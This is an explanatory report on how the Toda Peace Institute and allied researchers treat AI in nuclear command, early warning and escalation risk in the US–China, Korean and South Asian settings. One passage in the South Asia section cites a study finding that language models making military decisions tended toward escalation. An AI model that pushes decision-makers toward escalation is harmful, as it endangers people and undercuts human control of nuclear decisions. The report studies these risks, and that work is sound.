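# The Toda Peace Institute on AI in nuclear command, control and communications

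## The Toda Peace Institute and the place of AI in nuclear command

The Toda Peace Institute is a peace research organisation in Tokyo. Daisaku Ikeda, a Buddhist philosopher and president of the lay movement Soka Gakkai International, founded it on 11 February 1996 in honour of his mentor, Josei Toda, according to the institute's *History*. The institute's *About Us* describes it as independent and nonpartisan, pursuing a more just and peaceful world through policy-oriented research. Soka Gakkai counts it as an affiliate in *Toda Peace Institute Celebrates 25th Anniversary*. Its nuclear work falls mainly under two of its five research programmes, one on arms control and one on Northeast Asia. The institute's *Cooperative Security, Arms Control and Disarmament* commits the arms control programme to ending nuclear competition and restoring regional and global security mechanisms. That text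 is old, as its aims still include protecting the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which ended in 2019.

Toda mostly commissions policy briefs and reports from outside scholars and former officials and convenes experts at workshops, some of them closed. A view attributed to Toda is therefore nearly always that of someone it invited. Foedit (2026), in *Nuclear Futures*, summarised a conference held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, so a claim in such a summary may be one unnamed speaker's opinion. The written work needs similar care, since Foedit's report carries a notice that its views are the author's and not necessarily Toda's.

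Toda's writers discuss AI in nuclear command within work on other subjects, such as arms control, new weapons and social media, rather than as an established subject of its own. They tend to assume that the reader knows how a nuclear warning travels.

### From missile warning to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold a nuclear launch. The American general John Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many conventional sensors and networks feed into them (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). "AI in NC3" can therefore mean a filter on radar data, a chatbot that summarises intelligence, or a machine that fires missiles, and the risks of each are very different.

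Time pressure makes the system dangerous. A missile can arrive as little as 10 to 12 minutes after firing, according to the Toda brief *Social Media Arrives on the Nuclear Stage* (Hayes, 2019). A state that plans to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads land, has to fit everything described below into those minutes. Shanahan adds that leaders may have days or weeks in a slower crisis.

Early warning starts with long-range radars and with satellites whose infrared detectors pick up the heat of a rocket engine. Some states use both so that one can confirm the other. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, Agahi (2026) writes that much of this work is already semi-automatic, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and people interpreting the result.

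AI could improve the filter. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. But a match with a known missile only establishes that the object is a missile, not whether it is a test, a conventional strike or the start of a nuclear war. There is also no data from real nuclear missile attacks to train software on, because none have happened.

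An enemy can also corrupt the data. Sauer's Toda report, *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024), lists jamming, false signals and cyberattacks among the ways to neutralise early warning. Shanahan warns that when several AI models pass results to one another, a small error in one may grow as it moves up the chain.

The readings go to an assessment centre, where computers collect and display them and officers decide whether they indicate an attack. AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence reports faster than a person can, and point out connections that an analyst would miss. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for such technology.

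The main human danger at this stage is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when officers have little time, the evidence is ambiguous and the stress is extreme. Agahi worries that a system may detect a launch correctly but have no information about the political dispute that would explain it.

The best-known case, which Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was at his console in Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow, when the Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Protocol required him to confirm the attack to senior command. He reported a false alarm instead, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had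 apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines.

People usually tell this story as an argument for keeping a human in the loop, the rule that a person must approve an action before a system carries it out. It also supports part of the case for better software, which might have caught the faulty reading before it reached Petrov's screen. But rare errors can still get past better software, and an officer who has seen a system be right for ten years has much less reason to doubt it than Petrov had to doubt a new and immature one.

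If the assessment centre believes the warning, military commanders take it to the head of state with options for a response. This stage relies heavily on secure communications and prepared strike plans. AI could add decision support, which is software that sorts information or proposes options while a human makes the decision.

Shanahan worries that a leader may not know which parts of a briefing came from a machine. An analyst far outside NC3 might use a language model to draft an assessment, another office might build on it, and the result could reach a president unlabeled. He wants officials to disclose any such use. He also called the language models of September 2025 too brittle and opaque for this kind of analysis. Models have improved a good deal since then, but the case for disclosure does not depend on how good they are, because a leader with six minutes left has no time to ask where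 a sentence came from.

False material, such as a deepfake of a rival head of state, can also reach the leader by other routes. Hayes doubts that any commander would act on social media alone, but he worries that a post, added to ambiguous sensor data, could change an assessment from "no attack underway" to "possible attack".

The leader's launch order goes over protected links to the crews, who check that it is authentic and carry it out. Machines already encrypt and relay the order, so AI could only make this stage faster, and doing so would remove the last human check. Governments also find it easiest to agree on human control at this stage, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in November 2024. Shanahan considers automated launch authority among the gravest risks but relatively easy to prohibit. The earlier stages are a harder problem because a human can keep the final decision and still base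 it on information distorted by faulty software.

AI can also raise the danger before anyone sees a missile. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, rests largely on submarines and mobile launchers that an enemy cannot find. Sauer and Shanahan both fear that AI could find them by analyzing large amounts of sensor data. A government that expects to lose its weapons, or the system that commands them, has a reason to fire early. This first-strike pressure may arise even if the tracking doesn't work, as long as the government believes it does.

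A mistaken warning and the fear of being disarmed can both lead to inadvertent escalation, in which error or misreading makes a conflict more violent without anyone intending it.

### The public position on AI in NC3

Outsiders know little about how much nuclear-armed states already use AI. In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) describe both the United States and China as opaque about this, and blame it on a rivalry in which each puts advantage ahead of stability.

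The clearest official statement that Shanahan quotes came from General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, in March 2025. He told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Cotton thus committed the command to using AI in the decision-making process while leaving the decisions to humans.

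Experts disagree about whether AI is already being integrated into nuclear command systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures, though he thought indirect use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, a brief by the Indian nuclear scholar Manpreet Sethi, describes machine learning as increasingly integrated into nuclear command systems. Sethi wrote it for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a Seoul-based group of security experts and former officials that works with Toda.

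The disagreement is partly about what NC3 includes. If it includes early warning, as in the definition above, Shanahan's statement looks too strong, because a contractor was already building machine-learning software to sort missile tracks for the Space Force in 2024. His statement is easier to defend if NC3 covers only the systems for decision and launch, though neither definition rules out secret programmes.

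Uses of AI far from the launch decision are less disputed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies predictive maintenance and operational planning as areas where AI could make the nuclear enterprise more efficient, and includes meaningful human control among five principles for using AI. Shanahan would add warhead design and weapon safety to those areas.

The argument is harder to settle for warning systems, where AI could bring both benefits and dangers. The American nonprofit NTI (2025) lists "improved warning confidence" as an opportunity and new pathways to nuclear escalation as a risk. It concludes that the United States should modernise by innovating, rather than by replacing Cold War systems like for like. Shanahan is more cautious. He accepts that better warning could be stabilising, but thinks the danger of faster decisions and less human involvement probably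 outweighs the gains. The main issue is how people use the time that AI saves. AI makes the system safer if officers spend that time checking the warning, but if commanders come to expect a quicker answer, officers lose the extra time and do less checking.

### What Toda has published

Toda appears to have published no brief devoted to NC3 or to AI's role in it. Its closest work is one conference report, a few commissioned papers, some short commentaries and a research project that began in 2026.

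Foedit, a doctoral student, wrote the conference report, which is dated 20 January 2026 and is number 266 in Toda's series. It summarises a meeting that Toda convened with the Centre on Conflict, Development and Peacebuilding in Geneva. One of the meeting's seven sessions dealt with new technologies, including AI. Elsewhere, the report briefly mentions AI's effect on nuclear decision-making. It is Toda's most recent substantial text on the subject, and it discusses NC3 only in general terms.

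Among the commissioned papers, Hayes's Policy Brief 66 of November 2019 deals most directly with NC3. It is entirely about early warning and launch decisions, and it follows the path from sensor to commander, but the technology it examines is social media. Hayes mentions AI once, in a list of new technologies that might create new kinds of error when the United States adds them to its old command system. APLN also issued the brief in a joint series of its own, so it is not purely a Toda product.

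AI has a larger role in Sauer's Report 204, of 16 December 2024, as one of several technologies that could expose nuclear forces, early warning and command systems to attack. But Sauer mainly argues that advanced conventional weapons could one day replace nuclear deterrence, and only a small part of the paper covers command systems. SIPRI published a version of the same paper that month, titled *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024).

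Toda's other nuclear papers provide background. The Toda Peace Institute (2022) argued in its July brief, No. 133, that technological and political change has brought the world to the edge of a new nuclear age. In brief No. 188 of April 2024, in the Toda Peace Institute's *Policy Briefs & Resources*, Sverre Lodgaard discusses preparations for fighting a nuclear war and asks whether confidence-building measures (hotlines, notifications and other steps that make misreading less likely) could ease tensions. *Nuclear Arms Control in Crisis* (Carlson and Tilemann, October 2025) is about reviving arms control in the Asia-Pacific.

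Of the five papers listed in the Toda Peace Institute's *Policy Briefs on Cooperative Security, Arms Control and Disarmament*, dated October 2024 to February 2025, only Sauer's is about AI and nuclear weapons. The others cover the military balance in Europe, the fall of the Assad government in Syria, the arms trade and the BRICS countries.

Toda's short commentaries offer less on AI in nuclear command than their titles suggest. Byrd (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Is a Threat to Society*, published on 23 November, discusses deepfakes, public trust and AI-controlled weapons, but not nuclear arms. Deen (2023), in *A Nuclear Attack by Design — or by Accident — Must Never Happen*, interviewed Hirotsugu Terasaki of Soka Gakkai International about nuclear danger, but they did not discuss AI. The interview first ran on the news site IDN on 27 November, and Toda then republished it. In it, Terasaki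 mentions briefs on China, India and Pakistan that Toda published with other institutions, including one by Sethi. That brief on nuclear risk is Toda's work, but Sethi's writing on AI in nuclear command was for APLN. The Toda Peace Institute also lists commentaries called "Artificial intelligence wars" and "Drone technology and the future of nuclear weapons", the latter from about August 2025, but neither title refers to command or warning.

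On 13 March 2026, Toda co-organised an online forum on nuclear close calls, where Yanliang Pan warned that bringing AI into nuclear command systems was raising the risk of an accidental launch, according to Soka Gakkai International's *Forum on Nuclear Close Calls Challenges the Dangerous Myth of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pan works for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, another of the organisers, so the warning is Pan's rather than Toda's.

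The Toda Peace Institute's *Preventing and Managing Nuclear Risk in Northeast Asia* (2026) describes a joint research project with APLN. The plan is for 10 to 12 experts to produce six to eight papers and a synthesis report with policy recommendations, with a workshop in Tokyo in September 2026. The project covers threat perceptions, first-strike pressure, No First Use (a pledge not to use nuclear weapons unless attacked with them first) and the erosion of the nuclear taboo. AI does not appear in the project description, although first-strike pressure is one of the topics where it would matter most.

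## What Toda's conference and authors say about AI and nuclear risk

Toda's fullest discussion of AI and nuclear weapons took place at its Geneva conference on 30 and 31 October 2025. Participants spent most of the conference on the collapse of US–Russian arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and the politics of disarmament. They discussed AI mainly in the fifth session, on whether new technologies upset or maintain the "delicate balance of terror", a Cold War phrase for mutual deterrence.

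The public account of that session is the summary by Foedit, who researches groups that campaign for the right to asylum. Because of the Chatham House rule, readers cannot tell whether a claim about AI came from an engineer, a former official or a campaigner, or how many people agreed with it. Foedit attributes some claims in the technology session to "the speaker" or "the presentation" and leaves others unattributed. Foedit reports agreement on some other subjects, writing for instance that the group "converged" on the view that nuclear weapons cannot provide security in the long run.

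The rule lets people speak more freely, and a meeting like this can show which dangers specialists worry about and how they reason, but not how likely those dangers are. Foedit cites no study, test or incident to support the claims about AI, so readers can judge them only by their reasoning.

### Dangers to warning and command

The session's broadest claim is that AI, cyber capabilities and space systems affect one another, so nobody can assess the effect of one in isolation. Foedit gives no example, but this could easily happen in early warning. Suppose a state uses AI to combine readings from its satellites and radars. An intruder who alters the satellite data could make the software report an attack with high confidence. If an anti-satellite weapon has already destroyed a second satellite, officers have one less way to check the report. Engineers who tested only the software or only the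 network's security would miss the problem.

Hypersonic missiles can also push a state towards using AI, even if the missiles themselves contain none. In the Toda policy brief *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, Altmann (2020) writes that a hypersonic cruise missile covers 1,500 kilometres in 9 to 15 minutes, while a subsonic one takes 80. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which a rocket carries into space before they glide back through the upper atmosphere, stay below the horizon of ground radars for longer than ballistic missiles do. They can also turn in flight, so a satellite may detect the launch without revealing the target. This leaves officers with less time and poorer information, which makes fast software more attractive even though its input is then least reliable.

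Foedit also writes that better sensing, tracking and remote surveillance expose weapons that states once thought hidden, and that missile defences and hypersonic weapons can "under certain conditions" reduce confidence in second-strike capability. These technologies reinforce one another, because if a state could find and destroy most of a rival's launchers, its missile defences would only have to stop the few missiles that survived. The Arms Control Association, in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, adds that autonomous weapons loitering near nuclear forces could erode confidence in a state's ability to retaliate.

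Foedit does not specify the conditions, which are probably demanding. An attacker would have to locate nearly all of the rival's weapons at the same time and track them until its own missiles arrived. But first-strike pressure depends on what the rival believes. A government that fears losing its launchers may plan to fire on warning, which makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

The speed of change adds to the risk of miscalculation. Foedit reports a concern that states are racing to deploy systems they may not have fully tested. Operators would then discover faults while the systems were in use, possibly during a crisis, and rivals with little experience interpreting the new systems' behaviour might mistake a malfunction for a deliberate move.

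### How better warning can help and harm

Foedit also reports a more hopeful argument, that AI could strengthen decision-making and make networks more resistant to cyberattack, but does not explain how. The Arms Control Association describes ambitious proposals for algorithms that would offer a president a menu of responses to a confirmed attack. There is a stronger case for a more modest use, filtering out false alarms.

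Suppose that an attack occurs on 1 day in 10,000, that sensors catch 99% of attacks, and that they raise a false alarm on 1 peaceful day in 1,000. A million days would then include 100 attacks, and the sensors would catch 99 of them. The other 999,900 days would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is

99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

The sensors seem very accurate, yet ten alarms in eleven are false because peaceful days vastly outnumber attacks. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about 100 false alarms remain alongside the 99 real ones. The chance that an alarm is real then rises from about 9% to 99 ÷ (99 + 100), or about 50%, so about half of the alarms an officer sees are still false.

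| Invented system | Real alarms per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sensors | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Sensors that catch every attack | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |

The gain also depends on what the officers do. Suppose they have learned to distrust the original system and wrongly accept only 5% of its false alarms. About 50 false alarms per million days then reach the head of state. If automation bias leads them to accept half of the improved system's 100 false alarms, the number is still 50. If they accept more than half, the improved system is more dangerous than the original. Their trust may not rise that far, since officers with fewer alarms have more time to check each one, but the Geneva summary contains no evidence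 either way.

A second sensor helps much more than a better filter, as long as the two sensors fail independently. The claim about technologies that act on one another matters most here. If the same AI program processes both sets of readings, or the same intruder alters both, one fault can produce two matching false alarms, and officers would then take the second as confirmation of the first.

These results also depend on the assumed rate of attack. One day in 10,000 means an attack about every 27 years, but no nuclear missile attack has ever happened. If the true rate is ten times lower, the chance that an alarm from the improved system is real falls back to about 9%. In a severe crisis, with an attack on 1 day in 100, even the original system's alarms would be real about 91% of the time. The right response to the same signal can therefore vary greatly, depending on a political judgement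 that radar cannot provide. A leader who wrongly believes that war is close will also trust the alarm too much.

At the March 2026 forum on nuclear close calls, Yanliang Pan described a 1995 false alarm in which Russian radars in poor condition mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American nuclear missile, according to Soka Gakkai International's account of the talk. Pan also blamed miscommunication and the pressure to launch on warning. Better software might have helped with the radars, but it would have done little about the other two causes.

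### A shorter path to a bomb

One speaker in Geneva argued that current debates often exaggerate AI's immediate risks and overlook subtler ones. The speaker was concerned about proliferation, meaning the spread of nuclear weapons to more states and the growth of existing arsenals. This risk is separate from NC3, since AI could help a state build a bomb even if no warning centre or command post used AI.

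The speaker worried that AI could help latent nuclear states, and did not expect it to let just anyone build a bomb. Latent states have much of the necessary industry and expertise but no weapon. Such a state might combine AI with 3D printing and precision engineering to finish a weapon sooner and with less risk of detection. Foedit lists open-weight models among the tools. Anyone can download these and run them privately, so the developer cannot see what users ask or cut them off.

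Other governments can respond only after they discover a secret programme and before the weapon is ready. AI could shorten that period by delaying discovery and speeding up the work. The speaker considered international verification too slow, underfunded and reactive to keep up, and compared AI to a crocodile that looks manageable today but will outgrow its controls.

The argument is plausible, but Foedit gives no estimate of the time saved. A state still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, fairly conspicuous facilities that software cannot replace. The session recognised that AI could also help inspectors combine data from many sources and analyse satellite images and environmental samples, such as dust carrying traces of nuclear material.

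Another Toda author, Futter (2022), suggests in *Mapping The Emerging Strategic Stability And Arms Control Landscape* that advanced non-nuclear weapons could discourage proliferation. Futter argues that they could make a new nuclear force harder to establish and keep, because stronger states could find it or block its missiles. Some governments might then decide that a bomb was not worth building.

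Both arguments could be right, in which case a first bomb would become easier to build and a small arsenal harder to protect. A state that built one anyway would have a few vulnerable weapons and probably an immature warning system. It would face strong pressure to strike first, so the spread of nuclear weapons could also make failures of command more likely.

### Toda's papers from 2020 to 2025

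Toda's signed papers are easier to assess than the conference summary. In its *Policy Briefs List*, only two titles numbered 146 to 287 mention AI, and they are about toxic speech and deliberation for peacebuilding. The older nuclear papers are now most useful for showing how the concern developed.

In 2020 that concern was mainly about cyberattacks against NC3, which were the focus of *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (Kane and Mayhew, 2020). Angela Kane is a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Noah Mayhew was a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Development and Peace Foundation in Bonn first published the paper, and Toda reissued it in August 2020 as Policy Brief 86.

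Kane and Mayhew start from the difficulty of identifying who is behind a cyberattack. A state whose nuclear installation came under attack might take it for the start of a first strike, and might blame the wrong country. They also point to American interest, since at least 2015, in stopping enemy missiles before they take off ("left of launch"), possibly by cyber means. A state that expects such an attack is under pressure to strike first. They write of a threat to "first-strike capability", but the reasoning applies at least as well to the ability to retaliate.

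Kane and Mayhew could draw on real cyberattacks, including the one that paralysed Estonian government networks in 2007 and the Stuxnet virus, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010. They cited a UN count of 23 countries that had shown evidence of offensive cyber capabilities. But neither attack affected a nuclear command system, and they thought a nuclear strike resulting from cyberweapons was "seemingly out of reach" at the time. They gave AI much less attention. They expected autonomy to spread to every domain of warfare, "perhaps even the nuclear domain", but did not describe what it would do there.

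A month later, in Policy Brief 89, Altmann described a more specific mechanism. If two fleets of autonomous weapons face each other at such close range that missiles arrive within seconds, each side has to program an immediate response or risk losing its weapons before they can fire. One false alarm could then start a "flash war", as each side's software reacts to the other's. Altmann was writing about battlefield weapons, and a nuclear launch decision normally takes minutes and involves people. But if a flash war destroyed radars or satellites, those people could have to interpret a real attack with fewer instruments.

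Altmann also noted that minor changes to a picture could make image recognition fail. He was describing the software of 2020, which has since improved a great deal. The point still matters in a nuclear setting, because an enemy would have good reason to look for changes that fool the system.

In 2022 Toda published a wider survey of the danger, Policy Brief 133, by Futter, a professor at the University of Leicester. It lists "applications of Artificial Intelligence across all parts of the nuclear enterprise" among many disruptive technologies. Futter focuses less on the individual technologies than on three military tasks they make easier: finding and destroying hidden nuclear weapons, attacking NC3, and intercepting missiles. His evidence is weapons programmes and tests, such as India's 2019 anti-satellite test, and he documents no use of AI inside a command system.

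Futter's main conclusion is that political decisions about technology matter more than the technology itself. This usefully corrects the idea that AI must destabilise deterrence, since a government can choose whether to use a sensor to check warnings or to hunt submarines. But rivals often cannot see that choice and have to plan around what the sensor could do. In an example from Futter's own brief, Russia and China came to regard American missile defences aimed at North Korea and Iran as a threat to themselves. Political restraint would therefore reassure rivals only if they could observe it.

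AI is much more prominent in *Drone Technology and the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Serim, 2025), a commentary that Toda republished from the political science blog The Loop on 25 August 2025. It covers command and warning as well as drones. Serim argues that AI-enabled drones could carry nuclear weapons or help other weapons get through by deceiving and disrupting air defences. More precise targeting could let a state manage with fewer warheads. Constant drone surveillance could help protect the ability to retaliate by giving earlier warning of an attack.

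Most of the dangers Serim then lists, such as misread signals, corrupted data and weaker human oversight, apply to any AI used in warning or command. A danger more specific to drones is that adding them to nuclear arsenals could make it harder to tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one.

The evidence for these claims is thin. Serim relies mainly on the general importance of drones in Ukraine, and cites no example of a nuclear-armed drone or of a drone being tested for nuclear early warning. Futter had at least named a related weapon, Russia's uncrewed Status-6 nuclear torpedo.

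Serim's argument that drones would stabilise relations between nuclear states also has a gap. A drone that can watch for threats to its owner's launchers can also search for a rival's launchers, and Serim lists more precise strikes on enemy nuclear forces among the possible benefits. Drones that reassure their owner could therefore increase the pressure on the rival to strike first.

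## US–China rivalry, the Korean Peninsula and South Asia

The pressure a state feels to strike first depends on its rival, how many weapons it has and how well it can hide them. Toda has commissioned work on nuclear danger in three Asian settings, but most of it leaves AI out or barely mentions it. The specialist writing on AI in these regions comes from APLN, whose *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* lists papers on AI in the armed forces of South Korea, Japan, Australia, India and Pakistan.

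The two organisations are partners in the 2026 project on nuclear risk in Northeast Asia, which Toda funds with a grant. They held the project's workshop in Tokyo on 22 and 23 September 2026, with experts from Japan, South Korea, China, the United States, India and Russia. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *Managing First-Strike Pressures, the Nuclear Taboo, and Proliferation Risks in Northeast Asia* (2026), participants discussed North Korea's doctrine and growing doubts about whether Washington would defend its allies. The context included a Pentagon review of its guidance on using nuclear weapons and senior officials' remarks about more tactical nuclear options for regional wars.

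AI does not appear in Toda's account of the workshop or in APLN's page of the same title (2026), which sets out the research themes. Someone may still have raised it at the workshop. The organisations plan to publish the papers jointly, but none appears to have come out by mid-November 2026.

### The United States and China

The Toda Peace Institute warns that China is expanding its arsenal while outsiders increasingly question its No First Use pledge and its purely retaliatory posture. It also warns that erratic signals from Washington may lead China to doubt American restraint. The project description offers no evidence for either judgement, presumably leaving that to the papers still to come.

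A No First Use pledge commits a government to absorbing a nuclear attack before it retaliates, and few leaders would accept that unless they expected enough of their weapons to survive. If they lose that confidence, they can build more weapons, hide them better or plan to launch on warning. Under a launch-on-warning plan, keeping the pledge depends on the warning system being accurate. A government could argue that launching once it has confirmed an incoming attack still counts as retaliation, but if the alarm was false, it would have used nuclear weapons first while believing it had kept its pledge.

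Arms control does little to restrain any of this. APLN's *Quarterly Nuclear Memo* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 4 February 2026. The two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since the 1970s, and China is expanding its arsenal with no arrangement in place that might constrain it.

*China and AI-Military Integration*, an APLN brief from May by Jingdong Yuan of the University of Sydney, examines how Chinese analysts think AI fits into this rivalry. Yuan (2026) reports that they fear American AI-enabled surveillance could find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, which long-range precision weapons, conventional or nuclear, could then destroy. They also fear that AI could improve American missile defences.

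The danger is greater because China's conventional and nuclear forces share some bases, missiles and command links, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. In a war over Taiwan, an American strike on a command post that directs conventional missiles could look to Beijing like an attempt to cut off its nuclear forces. AI could make this more likely by finding such posts faster than planners can work out whether they also direct nuclear forces.

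Yuan finds that Chinese analysts' trust in AI in their own command systems also remains fairly low, and that they insist on human intervention. They worry about unexplainable errors, having less time to decide, and compromised data. For example, an enemy could contaminate the data used to train recognition software, or change the look of its mobile launchers so that the software no longer recognises them.

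Despite this caution, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has made AI a pillar of its modernisation plan for 2035. Yuan also cites American research which found that China has placed advanced sensors in the oceans and space, and hopes eventually to track US submarines around the world. China is therefore pursuing much the same ability that its analysts fear the United States having.

Yuan also reports that many Chinese experts are less worried. They see no clear sign that nuclear-armed states intend to apply AI to nuclear weapons themselves, and they expect it to change conventional forces more than nuclear ones. They think states can preserve stability by hardening, hiding and duplicating their nuclear forces. Yuan does not say how many analysts hold each view or which of them influence policy.

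It is much less clear what China has built. Yuan calls public information on AI in Chinese NC3 "scant", and the Chinese literature deals mostly with American and Russian systems, so it is a better guide to what Chinese analysts fear than to what the PLA does. Yuan adds that the major nuclear powers are pursuing AI in NC3 because they assume their rivals are doing the same. If so, secrecy drives the competition, because neither the US nor China can show that it is holding back.

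The two militaries also have little experience of discussing nuclear matters. Washington and Moscow began serious exchanges after the Cuban missile crisis, but Yuan finds no parallel between Washington and Beijing, whose nuclear talks stalled even among unofficial experts. Leaders have had more contact since then. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents issued a four-point peace declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Ryan's (2026) Toda commentary on UN reform, *After Shenzhen, the Wider UN Membership Must Shape Reform*. Contact between presidents may calm a crisis, but it gives warning officers no practice interpreting the other side's systems.

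### The Korean Peninsula

North Korea's doctrine includes the first use of nuclear weapons, according to the Toda Peace Institute's description of the project. Such a doctrine lets a country with weaker conventional forces threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war. The threat is hardest to control when the leader making it has few nuclear weapons and expects to lose them in the first hours. North Korea also continues to improve its missiles, and in late 2025 it unveiled its first nuclear-powered submarine built to carry ballistic missiles. Between 70 and 77 percent of South Koreans support acquiring nuclear weapons.

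In Toda's Policy Brief 254, *Building Mutual Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula Through Stable Coexistence*, Frank Aum (2025), a former Pentagon adviser on Korea, argues that the two sides want incompatible outcomes. North Korea demands acceptance as a nuclear state, while South Korea and the United States seek its disarmament and, eventually, a democratic unified Korea. Aum does not discuss AI, but he says the hostile language of the South's "kill chain" and massive retaliation plan adds to the tension.

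The two Koreas also have little chance of clearing up a misunderstanding. In August 2025 Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, said the North had no interest in dealing with the South, even if Seoul postponed military exercises. She cited a US–South Korean consultative group as evidence of hostility, describing it as focused on a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

South Korea plans to use AI in all three parts of its "three-axis" system, which Suon Choi of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses describes in an APLN brief, *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (2026). In the kill chain, which is meant to find and destroy North Korean missiles before launch, AI would identify and track targets so that commanders could decide on a strike sooner. In missile defence, it would predict trajectories, assign interceptors and reduce false alarms. In the third part, large-scale retaliation, it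 would support commanders' decisions and assess the damage.

These are mostly aims, and Choi reports no tests of the software's performance. South Korea's existing capabilities are more modest, such as AI that analyses surveillance footage at front-line units. The country is also adding AI analysis and automated decision support to the system it uses with the United States to command combined operations, and wants the upgrade working by 2029. Spending on AI for command, intelligence, target identification and autonomous driving has risen fourfold in a year, to 142.7 billion won.

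Choi argues that North Korea might use nuclear weapons early if it believed this system could destroy its arsenal. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so this AI is used in its conventional forces, not in nuclear command, but it could still help start a nuclear war.

If North Korea moved its mobile launchers out of their shelters during a crisis only to protect them, South Korean software might classify the movement as preparation for launch. A commander with a shortened decision cycle would have less time to look for another explanation. If South Korea then readied its own missiles, North Korea would have new evidence that an attack was coming.

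Choi also sees a danger in how AI systems share data. When many weapons depend on one network, an attack on a single hub could paralyse the whole command system. North Korea might jam or strike that hub for a limited purpose, and Seoul or Washington might mistake this for the start of a much larger attack and respond accordingly.

Choi also thinks that AI monitoring of the demilitarised zone could provide more accurate data and reduce false alerts. South Korea has told the United Nations that AI can lower the risk of miscalculation by improving the analysis of how other actors behave. Both arguments are reasonable, but they mainly concern how well South Korea judges events. Better information in Seoul would not reassure Pyongyang, which might reasonably conclude that the same information could guide a strike.

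Neither Choi nor Toda's Korean work presents any evidence about AI in North Korea's nuclear command or early warning.

### China, India and Pakistan

Toda's main work on South Asia is *Managing the China, India and Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma* (Kulkarni 2022), Policy Brief 134, published jointly with APLN in July 2022. It synthesises a February 2022 workshop with experts from the region, who thought China, India and Pakistan were unlikely to use nuclear weapons deliberately but saw a high risk of accidental or inadvertent use. The brief also calls the trilemma a "low-risk but high-impact" threat. These two descriptions are consistent only if "high" means high relative to deliberate use, and Kulkarni gives no estimate that would settle whether it does.

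The trilemma arises because China arms in response to the United States, India in response to China, and Pakistan in response to India. India wants a credible minimum deterrent, but an arsenal large enough to deter China may look to Pakistan like far more than the minimum. A new American sensor could therefore affect Pakistan's arsenal even if no one in Washington had considered Pakistan. Some of the experts doubted that the links were this tight and preferred to treat the region as two separate rivalries.

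The three command systems differ in ways that affect where AI would be most dangerous. China's is highly centralised. India gives politicians more control and the military less. Pakistan says it does not delegate launch authority, but Kulkarni writes that its tactical nuclear weapons suggest some advance delegation to commanders in the field. If so, a faster conventional battle would put pressure on officers near the front, who see only part of the war.

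Kulkarni mentions AI only briefly, saying that AI and cyber weapons will make it easier to move from peace to war. Three later APLN publications examine AI in detail.

*Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks* (May 2025), by Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat of the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, addresses India's command system most directly. They saw no prospect of automation in Indian NC3 in the short to medium term, citing India's priorities, limited resources and immature defence AI industry.

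Their judgement is about automation, which they distinguish from AI. The Soviet "Dead Hand", a semi-automatic system for retaliating after an attack, needed no AI. India could use AI to analyse satellite images for its nuclear commanders without automating any decision. Patil and Rawat report that India is already combining precision weapons with satellite-based tracking and airborne sensors. This could matter to Pakistan even if India's nuclear command stayed entirely manual.

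Their claim that AI-dominated NC3 may tend to favour escalation is less well supported. They cite a 2024 study of language models making military and diplomatic decisions. Developers have since replaced those models many times, and there is no public evidence that any state has handed nuclear decisions to a language model. The study is a reason to test such systems before anyone relies on them, but it provides little evidence about how a radar filter behaves.

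Sahar Khan, an independent analyst formerly at the Stimson Center in Washington, starts from conventional forces in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, an APLN commentary from March 2026. Khan (2026) writes that AI does not yet run nuclear launch systems in the region, but India has automated air-defence networks and AI-assisted surveillance. In February 2026 Pakistan's air force completed Golden Eagle, an exercise that combined AI-enabled operations with strike drones and cyber warfare.

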